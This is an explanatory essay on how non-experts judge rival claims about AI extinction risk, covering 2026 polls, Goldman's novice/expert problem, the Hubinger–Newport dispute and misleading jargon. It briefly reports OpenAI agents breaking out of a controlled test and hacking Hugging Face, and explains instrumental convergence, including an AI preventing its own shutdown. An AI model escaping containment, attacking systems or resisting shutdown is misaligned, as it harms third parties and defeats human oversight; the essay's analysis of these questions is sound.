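# How Non-Specialists Evaluate Competing Claims About AI Risk

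## What non-specialists are being asked to judge

The debate over AI risk concerns whether advanced artificial intelligence could kill or permanently disempower humanity and, if so, what companies and governments should do. For decades its audience was a small group of researchers and philosophers. In 2026 it reached front pages, opinion polls and an American midterm campaign, and its audience grew to include a public that cannot check the technical claims. These non-specialists include experts in other fields, since a cardiologist is no more able than a truck driver to inspect the inside of an AI model.

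A newcomer in the autumn of 2026 would soon have met three claims. Some people warned that AI may kill everyone. Others answered that AI is a technology like earlier ones, which ordinary engineering, law and competition can control. Still others complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does to workers, children, privacy and the environment. The first two claims contradict each other, at least roughly. The third is about where attention goes, so it could be true even if the danger of extinction were real, and it is a mistake to treat it as a rebuttal of the first.

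The reassurance varies in tone. *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering*, a harsh 2026 Townhall column, calls the alarm a baseless moral panic and likens it to the Salem witch trials, but accepts that an AI model should not tell a troubled teenager how to harm herself.

Four terms recur across competing claims about AI risk. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, though definitions differ enough that two speakers may mean different things. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, though there is no agreed threshold. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend.

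A typical version of the warning is the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published in May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..." Several hundred researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies.

### How the dispute reached a mass audience

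In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) broke out of a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, reports that neither company knew at first. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him accusing the company of "gambling with our lives" and claiming that the people who build the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Non-specialists also have to judge how much weight to give an insider's word.

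Then, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the top American AI companies to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed it. President Trump dismissed the alarm as a "hoax", and the columnist in Townhall approved. In a four-day online Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown.

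### What the pollsters asked

At least four American polls in 2026 asked the public about the end of humanity. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on one that the magazine The Argument ran before the summer's events. The best known is Politico's, which the London firm Public First began online the day after Amodei's essay appeared. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) gives its figures. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) and *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026) each report a later poll.

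| Poll | Date in 2026 | Respondents | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, from Jain | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico/Public First, from The Express Tribune | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September | Adults nationwide | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
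| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, from ABC News | Published 21 October | Adults nationwide | High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |

Sampling error cannot explain a spread from 27% to 73%, since Politico's margin was 2.2 percentage points either way. Events may have changed some minds between June and September, but the three autumn polls fall within about six weeks of each other and still differ by forty points. Most of that gap is probably due to wording. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can still be "somewhat concerned" about it. Politico's 63% combines 17% who called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% who saw a "significant" risk and 26% who saw a "moderate" one. Without the "moderate" group, the total is 37%, close to the 33% who told Ipsos that the risk was high.

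Retellings of the poll tend to leave out the moderates. Politico wrote that 63% "say AI could destroy humanity one day", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Landymore's headline described that majority as "terrified". The same article reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none.

Answers about policy depend just as much on how the question is asked. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI is "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue for its benefits. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, had found that just under two-thirds favoured an immediate pause until safety is proven. That condition makes opposing a pause sound reckless, whereas Politico's respondents had to weigh the pause against the benefits of continued development.

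Slowing AI development is more popular than stopping it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% called a slowdown a good thing and 13% a bad thing. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% chose slowing down and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

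This worry was already widespread before the summer's events. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% gave that answer in February, months before the attack on Hugging Face. Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports a similar question that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC put to 2,140 adults in late September, after the attack, the resignation and the essay, and 64% said "too fast".

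Even that comparison is less reliable than it looks. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did, whereas the three answers in the AP-NORC poll account for 99% of respondents. Without the unsure group, Pew's figure rises to 75%, higher than September's.

The Townhall columnist made a worse comparison, claiming a "sea change" between December 2025, when Americans split about evenly over data centres, and Politico's 63% on the destruction of humanity. The two results come from different questions. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* looked at the same Politico poll and treated hostility to data centres and fear of AI as separate channels of opposition.

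Answers to Politico's poll differed little by party. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 60% of people who voted for Trump in 2024 and 70% of those who voted for Harris saw at least a moderate risk. Nearly all of that gap comes from the answer "significant", which 17% of Trump voters and 26% of Harris voters chose. In both groups 17% chose "almost certain", while 27% of Trump voters and 29% of Harris voters chose "moderate".

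Other polls show a wider split. In an October Ipsos poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans said the risk of extinction was high. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast, although YouGov (2026) had found a smaller gap on a similar question around the start of June, at 71% and 66%. The longest comparison is in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in the latest figures, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

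Liberals and conservatives started at the same level, and only one group's views changed. The percentages are consistent with three explanations. Conservatives may have followed a president who calls the warnings a hoax, liberals may have reacted out of dislike for him and the executives around him, or liberals may have found the new evidence more convincing.

### What a poll answer can express

Suppose three people each tell a pollster that the risk from AI is moderate. Anna dislikes the industry and would have given a gloomy answer to almost any question about it. Ben read about Coxon's resignation and found him believable. Carla followed an argument about how training might give an AI system goals that nobody intended, looked for its weakest step, and thinks the argument partly holds up. The pollster records the same answer for all three, but only Carla reached hers by weighing reasons.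 Anna's answer expresses a mood, and Ben's expresses trust in a source.

Some poll answers seem to reflect mood. The Talking Points Memo commentator warned against treating majority opinion on this subject as a guide to reality, and read the Politico figure as a measure of how strong the ill feeling towards AI is. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, worries most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. When he talked about machines that kill people, he brought up the film *Terminator* and said, "People relate to that."

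Age differences are weak evidence for the same conclusion. In AP-NORC polling, Americans under 30 reported more concern than those over 60. In Russia the order was reversed. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,800 adults, conducted from 3 to 6 November, which asked whether fears of AI slipping out of human control are justified or exaggerated. Overall, 59% chose "justified" and 31% "exaggerated"; the share choosing "justified" was 49% among those under 30 and 68% among those over 60. The two polls asked different questions, but if people were mainly weighing arguments about the technology, it is hard to see why older people would be less worried than younger people in one country and more worried in the other.

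Trust is harder to interpret because people can trust someone in one respect and not in another. About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Two weeks later, 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in those same leaders. These answers are compatible, since someone can think Amodei is sincere and still not want him in charge of the technology. But a respondent who distrusts the companies might rate the risk high because they hear the warnings as an admission against interest, or low because they hear them as a sales pitch.

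The Argument's poll is the best evidence that many answers fall short of a weighed judgement. While 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, only 6% named AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. Someone who had reasoned their way to probable extinction would presumably rank it above most other issues. Jain's title attributes the gap to not caring. Resignation could equally explain it. Theusch said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Or respondents may expect the danger to come long after the next election.

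A poll with fixed answers cannot show which of these readings is right, because it records people's conclusions but not how they reached them. Asking people why would help a little, though they can always give a reason that played no part in their answer. A researcher could detect trust by attributing the same claim to different speakers and seeing whether the answers change. The researcher could detect weighing by presenting a good objection and seeing whether it changes the answers, but an ordinary national poll includes neither test.

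### What an evaluation has to answer

People can give a pollster an opinion about AI risk without evaluating any particular claim, which would require working through some questions about it. Even a short claim can leave much open, as the Center for AI Safety's 22-word sentence does.

Non-specialists have to judge who is speaking, what the words mean, and what the sentence assumes. The signatories included people who know the technology well and people whose companies stand to gain or lose by how governments treat it, and some were both. "AI" might refer to the chatbots of 2023 or to a superintelligence that nobody had built. "Extinction" is narrower than existential risk, since it leaves out futures in which people survive without control. The sentence also assumes that there is some route from AI to extinction, which the signatories did not describe, and that somebody can make extinction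 less likely.

The sentence contains an empirical claim, that AI poses a risk of extinction, which is hard to settle. It also contains a judgement about what matters, that reducing the risk "should be a global priority", and evidence about AI systems alone cannot establish that. The signatories gave no probability or date for extinction. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance above 10% within the next decade, The Straits Times reports. People in the field call this kind of estimate a p(doom), and it is harder to interpret than to repeat.

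The same questions apply to the dismissals. Calling a fear a moral panic implies that it is out of proportion to its cause, so anyone who uses the phrase needs to have assessed the cause first. The comparison with Salem assumes that this fear is baseless too, which is the point in dispute. The Townhall columnist, citing eugenics, is right that majorities have believed terrible things. That is a good reason not to judge a claim by how many people believe it, but it doesn't show that this majority is wrong.

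The last question is what to do about the risk. Someone could sign the 2023 sentence and then favour more safety research, licensing or a ban, or could go on building AI, as several signatories did. The public also disagrees about the response. In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity and 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% of those asked saw such a risk but did not back a pause.

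## Choosing between experts who disagree

In early September 2026, two computer scientists publicly disagreed about the risk of human extinction from AI. Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Cal Newport, a computer science professor at Georgetown University, quoted him in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (2026) and argued that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, are too uneven and limited to become superintelligent on their own, even when they run as agents.

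Someone who cannot tell which expert is right about AI faces a problem that Goldman (2001) discussed in *Experts*. He asked whether people who remain novices can justifiably trust one supposed expert over another, and called this the novice/expert problem. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that laypeople's reliance on experts is always blind because they lack the experts' reasons. Goldman replied that novices who lack those reasons can still have grounds for thinking that one expert has better reasons than another. Similarly, a juror who did not see the crime can still find out whether a witness was there and has good eyesight.

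Alvin Goldman proposed five things to compare when experts disagree: their arguments and rebuttals, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials and how others appraise their expertise, the interests that might bias them, and how often they have been right before. He did not promise that these would settle every dispute, and called his conclusion "decidedly mixed".

### Following the argument

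Most premises in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot check them. Novices also have trouble judging how strongly the premises support the conclusion. But they can watch how a dispute goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other keeps leaving objections unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Quick, polished answers are poor evidence of knowledge, because coaching can produce them.

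In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined, saying that live debates are confrontational and do not serve the truth, and set out four arguments in writing. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander agreed about live debates, admitted that he had mainly wanted to watch Pinker squirm, and answered the four arguments in order. Pinker (2026) returned to the dispute in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a long article published in November. Because both men keep writing, a non-specialist can't choose between them by counting unanswered objections.

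Reading the experts' arguments can still help. Pinker argued that warnings of doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He said any real system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answered that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that models will at some point pass human intelligence.

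A novice can check the comparison between GPT-3 and GPT-6 by using them, but nobody can yet check the claim about GPT-9. A novice can also see that ranking the models does not establish whether a very intelligent machine would still have to wait for slow experiments, so that part of Pinker's objection needs a separate answer. The novice can then tell which disagreements matter, though not who is right.

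### Experts in what?

Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a field and can apply them to new questions in it. The claim that AI could kill everyone involves several fields. A machine-learning researcher may know how training shapes a model's behaviour and how well current safety methods work. Whether a hostile AI could kill billions of people also depends on pathogens, power grids and weapons. Machine-learning researchers have no special knowledge of whether a damaged society would recover or collapse, which is a question for historians, economists and engineers.

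Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert passes judgement in someone else's field. Hubinger's estimate covers every step from training to extinction, so he is trespassing in part of it. Experts who confidently deny the risk can trespass too. An economist who says that institutions would cope with advanced AI is assuming something about how capable it will be, which is a question outside economics.

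The science writer Philip Ball's strongest complaint in *Prospect* is that journalists covering the September warnings assumed that the people who make the technology must know best, and hardly asked where their claims came from. He describes an interview on the BBC's *Newsnight* in which Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, could only say "Wow. Oh my god." The linguist Emily Bender told Ball that the news media treat both the industry's enthusiasts and its prophets of doom with this kind of awe, while ignoring critics or putting them in a "sceptics box".

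Bender wants "many different kinds of expertise" in the debate, chiefly to counter the power of the technology companies. That is a reason to invite more people to speak, but it doesn't show that the insiders are wrong about their own systems. A linguist's training also isn't enough to determine what larger models will be able to do. Ball also makes the common objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

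Insiders may also matter as witnesses, because they see unreleased models and internal records. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic started the September argument, was a limited witness by that standard. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, reports that he had worked there for about six weeks, or a few months at most, though he had been at OpenAI before. But discrediting Coxon would not discredit the case for alarm, because more senior and better-credentialed people had said much the same at least four times since 2023, as Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

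Credentials are little help in ranking these speakers. Goldman treats a credential as a kind of agreement, in which established experts certify that a newcomer has mastered their field. Hinton's prize recognizes his contribution to AI and Newport's post certifies him as a computer scientist, but no institution certifies anyone in forecasting human extinction.

### What signatures add

If hundreds of specialists sign a warning, it is tempting to count each name as another piece of evidence. Goldman explains when that would be a mistake. Let H be the hypothesis that AI poses a serious risk of extinction, X the fact that one expert believes H, and Y the fact that a second expert believes it too. How far a novice should move towards H depends on how much likelier the two beliefs are if H is true than if it is false:

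P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The first bracket measures the evidence the novice gets from the first expert, and the second measures what the other expert adds. If the second expert is equally likely to follow the first whether H is true or false, the second bracket equals one and the second opinion gives the novice no further evidence about H.

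Suppose a novice thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real, and each expert has an 80% chance of believing in the danger if it is real and a 40% chance if it is not. Learning that one expert believes in it raises the novice's estimate to 33%. A second expert who reached the same view independently raises it to 50%, but even a hundred others who simply adopted the first expert's view would leave it at 33%.

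A second expert's agreement can add evidence even if it isn't completely independent of the first expert's opinion. The second expert may have started from the first one's reasons, looked for objections that the first never considered, and found that they fail. If the claim were false, this search would have had a chance of revealing it.

Signatures on an open letter fall somewhere between these cases. Most signatories of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement were able to criticise the argument, and some had presumably tried. But many people who worry about AI have read the same few authors and work with one another. An open letter also lists only the people who signed it, so readers cannot work out what share of the field it represents unless they know how many specialists saw the text and declined.

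Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, thinks Goldman is too strict and offers a qualified defence of counting experts. He agrees that "going by the numbers" is often a bad idea, but argues that additional opinions can count as evidence even when they aren't independent, and that the formal argument against this rests on an illegitimate assumption. A hypothetical case supports him. If a careful researcher examines several rival camps and decides to follow one, that choice is some evidence in the camp's favour, even if the researcher then repeats its opinions word for word.

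Coady also takes the idea of an information cascade from economics. In a cascade, people who see what others have chosen follow them and stop relying on their own information. The thousandth person to join may be acting reasonably, but their choice gives an observer almost no information. So a signature from someone known to have studied the problem, especially someone who began as a sceptic, should count for more than one from a person who signed because respected colleagues had.

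Sceptics can follow one another too. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* quotes several left-wing publications, including The Nation and The New Republic, that have converged on the idea that language models only predict the next word. Many of their readers now treat questions about what AI could do as settled. If the writers took the idea from each other, their agreement is also weak evidence.

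### Evidence or habit of thought?

In a New York Times column quoted by the journalist Jesse Singal, Newport questions whether the AI labs' warnings are independent of the Rationalists. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded this movement to help people think more clearly, and it has long worried about superintelligence. Newport writes that apocalyptic talk from AI leaders is "representative of how Rationalists always think about A.I." and does not mean the leaders have seen evidence that the public hasn't.

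One argument against treating alarm from people in the labs as a sign of hidden evidence is that Rationalist ideas have shaped many of them. On this view, Rationalists assume that AI will accelerate and transform the world, and think anyone who talks differently is uninformed. If so, people in the labs would sound alarmed whether or not they had seen anything new.

In *Will AI Kill You?*, Singal accepts that people who worry about AI safety come disproportionately from the Rationalists and from effective altruism, a related movement that tries to make charity more rational. He discloses that he donates to effective altruist causes and knows some of the people involved. But worrying about AI could also lead people to join these movements. Someone who finds the case for danger convincing has a reason to seek out the people who have discussed it longest, and would then seem to have picked up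 the worry from them.

The claim that these people would have been alarmed whatever they saw is harder to support. Newport compares them with calmer people outside the Rationalist movement: the Chinese government, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and American AI leaders with few ties to the movement. Singal is baffled that anyone would defer to the Chinese Communist Party on such a question, and points out that Huang has more reason than anyone to oppose a panic. Hinton's alarm is also hard to attribute to the movement, since he made his name in neural networks long before it existed.

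Newport quotes Samuel Marks, an engineer at Anthropic, as saying of AI developers, "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Both sides could use this claim. Senior people see more internal evidence, which would explain the pattern if the danger is real. But they have also spent longer among colleagues who share their assumptions, and companies may promote people who believe in the mission. A novice can't tell from Marks's remark which explanation is right.

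Singal's main reply is that a group's oddness does not refute its claims. AI could be dangerous even if rationalists have unconventional private lives and write at exhausting length. Singal is right, and the point counts against Newport's line in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that the Anthropic employees are "far too weird for us to expect them to ever act reasonably". But the reply does not answer Newport's column, which is about whether we can learn anything from the employees' alarm, since even members of a conventional group can repeat what they believed before they looked into the question.

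Even if the column's argument succeeds, it only removes the insiders' alarm from the evidence. The risk could still be high for reasons unrelated to how Rationalists talk. To show that the risk is low, Newport needs his separate technical claim that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that enlarging LLMs will not be nearly enough. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he also attacks the usual reply that a slightly superhuman AI would build a better one, which would build a better one still. He calls this a sleight of hand that spares people from explaining how the first such machine would work. His demand for a mechanism is reasonable, but failing to describe a machine doesn't prove that nobody will build it.

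The labs hold at least some evidence that outsiders lack. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, members of Congress complained in an August letter, published by Rep. Casar's office (2026), that the company had not released the relevant logs. OpenAI did let METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigate, but Singal reports that the company seriously limited what METR could see. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the withheld records would make people more or less worried.

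### Who gains from alarm, and who from calm

Goldman says a novice with nothing else to go on should trust an expert who has no reason to mislead over one who clearly does. He cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies, a kind of bias that can arise without anyone lying.

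The most common charge of bias in the AI debate is that the labs' warnings are marketing. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* was already accusing Sam Altman of "panic marketing" around the time of the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. In *Dear AI Companies* (June 2026), Newport calls such warnings "doom trolling" and says they are as absurd as Ford publicising the risk that its trucks will burst into flames. Tenbarge describes a billionaire campaign to profit from panic.

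Warning about AI risk could benefit AI companies in two ways. A company that says its product may end the world also suggests that the product is powerful. It may also frighten governments into making rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. In *It's Time to Investigate the AI Labs* (2026), Newport interprets Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown as a plan for the government to hold back competitors while the leading labs stay ahead.

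But Newport also gives an explanation that is hard to reconcile with this one. He writes that the labs are acting "outside market interest" and could stop work on their most dangerous agents with almost no effect on projected revenue. He guesses that a belief in technological salvation drives them. If he is right, the warnings are largely sincere. A company can be both sincere and self-interested, and he does mention OpenAI's interest in a stock-market listing. But someone who dismisses the warnings as a sales pitch and also cites the fanaticism of the people making them needs to say what each motive explains.

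Alarm about AI can also harm the labs. According to a criminal complaint, a 20-year-old man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house and then threatened to kill everyone inside OpenAI's headquarters. Altman afterwards asked the public to make the debate less heated. The columnist who describes this in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* tells readers at the top that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Few of the people quoted in this debate make such a disclosure so easy for a novice to find.

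Huang's interest is easier to identify, since Nvidia sells the chips and a slowdown could reduce its sales. Safety organisations need donors and governments to believe in the danger, but their staff may have joined because they already believed in it, so their funding doesn't explain their views well. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares have a bestselling book that predicts extinction. Critics also have readers to keep. Newport is a bestselling author whose audience comes to him for scepticism about technology.

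Goldman's simple rule rarely applies, because almost everyone has some interest. But a novice can give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" is unlikely to help it sell its products, so it deserves more weight than Amodei's statement that AI is powerful. It would be worth noticing if Huang called for a slowdown, whereas his calm is what one would expect whether or not he had looked into the danger.

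### Who has been right before

Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence. In his example, ordinary people cannot work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something, even if the novice has no idea how the method works.

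Forecasts of AI progress can be checked in the same way, and recent ones count against the sceptics. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with good forecasting records, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Alexander accuses Pinker of thinking further gains implausible each time a new GPT model came out, starting around GPT-2 in 2019. That is an opponent's summary, so a careful reader would check Pinker's original words.

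Optimists about the technology and people who predict catastrophe have poor records too. At the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where the field of AI got its name, some researchers expected machines to think like humans within a couple of decades. A computer did not beat the world chess champion until 1997, as Ball recalls, and that computer could do little else. Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement.

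Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) widens the comparison to predictions that nuclear war, overpopulation, pollution or global warming would destroy civilisation. Civilisation's survival is only a weak reason for caution about the next such prediction, because nobody alive could have observed the opposite result, and a nuclear war that did not happen may still have been likely. Palladium acknowledges that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should evaluate separately from the pattern of failed predictions.

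A good record of predicting AI progress supports only part of the case for extinction. Someone who correctly predicted that models would learn to write software has shown some understanding of how fast they improve, but not of what a superintelligence would want or whether people could stop it. Hubinger's estimate will not give him much of a record, because humanity's survival to 2036 would be compatible with a 10% chance of extinction.

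People also disagree about which results count. A reader commenting under Newport's essay objected that during 2026 AI had gone from below 2% to a complete solution on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles. Another replied that benchmarks test self-contained knowledge rather than raw intelligence. The score itself is also open to argument, because ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its standard software and 99.9% with features that OpenAI had designed.

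### When the cues conflict

Difficulties like these lead the philosopher Neil Levy, in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), to reject the idea that novices should try to choose between disagreeing experts. He agrees that people use Goldman's cues and that the cues filter out some bad sources, but he argues that they fail in lasting disputes, where people most need them. A skilled advocate can sound better than a real expert. Both sides have people with excellent credentials, and each accuses the other of groupthink and corrupt funding. To judge whether scientists depend on one another too much, a novice would have to know how much dependence is normal in that field, which only an expert knows. Levy considers a novice who settles the matter anyway to be trespassing, like an expert who passes judgment in another field.

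Levy argues that, in practice, people use cues such as credentials and track records to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a professor, and someone who trusts a dissident broadcaster will trust its guests. Checking credentials more carefully won't help a person who started out trusting the wrong sources. Track records don't solve the problem either, because a dispute usually ends once one is clear enough for everybody to read; "were the criterion useful," Levy writes, "we'd already have used it by now".

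The disagreement between Hubinger and Newport is a good test, because the cues point both ways.

| Cue | Hubinger | Newport |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Says that no plan yet exists for aligning superintelligence | Says which kinds of agent are dangerous and why LLMs are too limited to become superintelligent |
| Agreement | Coxon, Marks and Hinton | By his account, many computer scientists without ties to Silicon Valley |
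| Credentials | Heads alignment science at a leading lab | Professor of computer science |
| Interests | Works for a company that alarm could help or hurt | No stake in the labs, but an audience for criticism of them |
| Track record | His forecast runs to 2036 | His forecast has no date |

Levy is right about the choice between Hubinger and Newport. A novice who thinks inside access matters most will trust Hubinger, and one who thinks independence matters most will trust Newport. To choose well between those standards, the novice would need to know whether working in a lab reveals something important or just surrounds people with others who agree, which is what Newport and the insiders disagree about. Adding up the rows would not help, because the total would mostly reflect which institutions the novice already trusted.

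His own advice, to trust well, does not settle the question either. Someone who trusts scientific academies and established universities gets a clear answer on climate change, but on AI risk finds a Nobel laureate calling a 10% chance of extinction "not unreasonable" and a Georgetown professor calling superintelligence a fairy tale.

Levy's case is weaker in assuming that the novice has to pick a winner. Several of the cues justify a smaller conclusion. A novice who knows nothing about neural networks can still tell that Huang's calm is not disinterested, that a thousand signatures are not a thousand separate investigations, and that Coxon's short stay at Anthropic has no bearing on what Hinton thinks. Each of these removes a bad reason for believing one side. The novice may still be unsure, but with good reason, and that is better than believing one side for a bad reason.

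Levy would focus on changing the environment in which novices judge experts, so that signs of trustworthiness match actual reliability more often. He compares this to how growing cities, where buyers no longer knew the sellers, developed trade associations and regulation to vouch for goods. For AI, one such change would be to let people outside the labs see what insiders have seen. Newport wants Congress to hold a public inquiry into what OpenAI and Anthropic are building, how they test it and why. He expects it to expose reckless experiments and a strange ideology. If Hubinger is right, the same inquiry would show that evidence supported the alarm.

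## Specialised vocabulary and words with several meanings

A novice who has decided that Evan Hubinger is worth listening to still has to understand him. When he says Anthropic has no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence, he uses two technical terms. A careful reader may look up "superintelligence" but not "alignment", which most people already know as an ordinary word.

Newcomers to the debate over AI risk meet unfamiliar terms, such as "instrumental convergence", and everyday words that specialists use in a special sense, such as "safety" and "agent". They also meet terms that specialists define in different ways, such as "AGI". Readers can look up "instrumental convergence" in a glossary, but the definition they find for "AGI" will depend on who wrote it.

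### How the words mislead

Recursive self-improvement is the technical name for the process that Newport doubts, in which each AI builds a better one. Instrumental convergence is the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would find some of the same things useful, such as getting more computing power and preventing people from switching it off. Some AI researchers have never heard of instrumental convergence, and people who miss the idea can end up arguing against a different one. Steven Pinker has objected for years that people who fear AI are projecting an alpha male's psychology onto machines. His objection is a good reply to anyone who thinks an AI would crave power, but instrumental convergence doesn't depend on an AI craving power, since more computers would help even a system built only to prove theorems.

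Readers notice when they don't know a word, but they can miss a technical meaning in a word they do know. WAMC's *The Dangers of Hidden Jargon in Communicating Science* (2017) warns that this "hidden jargon" leaves people thinking they have understood. A newcomer might think an "aligned" model is morally good, but a model aligned with a criminal developer would help commit crimes. "Safety" can mean stopping a chatbot from encouraging a suicidal teenager or stopping an AI system from escaping human control, and a company could be good at one and bad at the other. In philosophy, an "agent" acts on its own aims, but software companies use the word for a program that carries out long tasks, so calling a product an agent is no evidence that it has aims of its own.

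Even people who know the technology can disagree over an ordinary word. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that today's AIs are "grown, not crafted", unlike other software. In *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, the blogger behind Internet of Bugs calls this deceptive, because people wrote the code that takes in a user's prompt and does the arithmetic. Only the billions of numbers the code uses, called parameters, came out of an automated process, and so did Google's search index.

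The book's claim is about the parameters, while the blogger insists that "software" includes both code and data. They may agree about where the code and the data came from, but they disagree about whether a language model's parameters are any more worrying than a search index, which people also can't read number by number. Arguing over the word "grown" can't settle that disagreement.

The blogger has a better case against the book's use of "superintelligence". The book's introduction describes AI "smarter than humanity collectively" and also AI that "exceeds every human at almost every mental task", which is a lower standard. A computer can beat every human at chess, but it took humanity collectively to invent the chess program. A reader can accept that AI could meet the lower standard without accepting that it could outwit everyone working together. The blogger concludes that the ambiguity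 is deliberate, but the quotation does not show this.

### Does plain language help?

Writers can replace unfamiliar words or define them. In *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019) tested both approaches on 650 people from an American online panel. Everyone read three short paragraphs, about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. About half the participants saw ten technical terms in each paragraph, while the others saw plain equivalents. The researchers also randomly offered about half of the participants definitions, which they could see by moving the mouse over underlined terms.

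People who read the version with jargon rated it 4.57 out of 7 for ease, compared with 5.27 for the plain version. Offering definitions made no difference. Those who found the text harder also tended to resist its message, and those who resisted it saw the technologies as riskier and supported them less. In a companion paper, *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*, Hillary Shulman and the same colleagues found that jargon made people feel less interested in science, less confident that they understood it and less qualified to discuss it. That paper also has 650 participants, apparently the same ones. In the Ohio State News article *The use of jargon kills people’s interest in science, politics*, Shulman warns, "Too many people think that if they just define their terms, everything is set."

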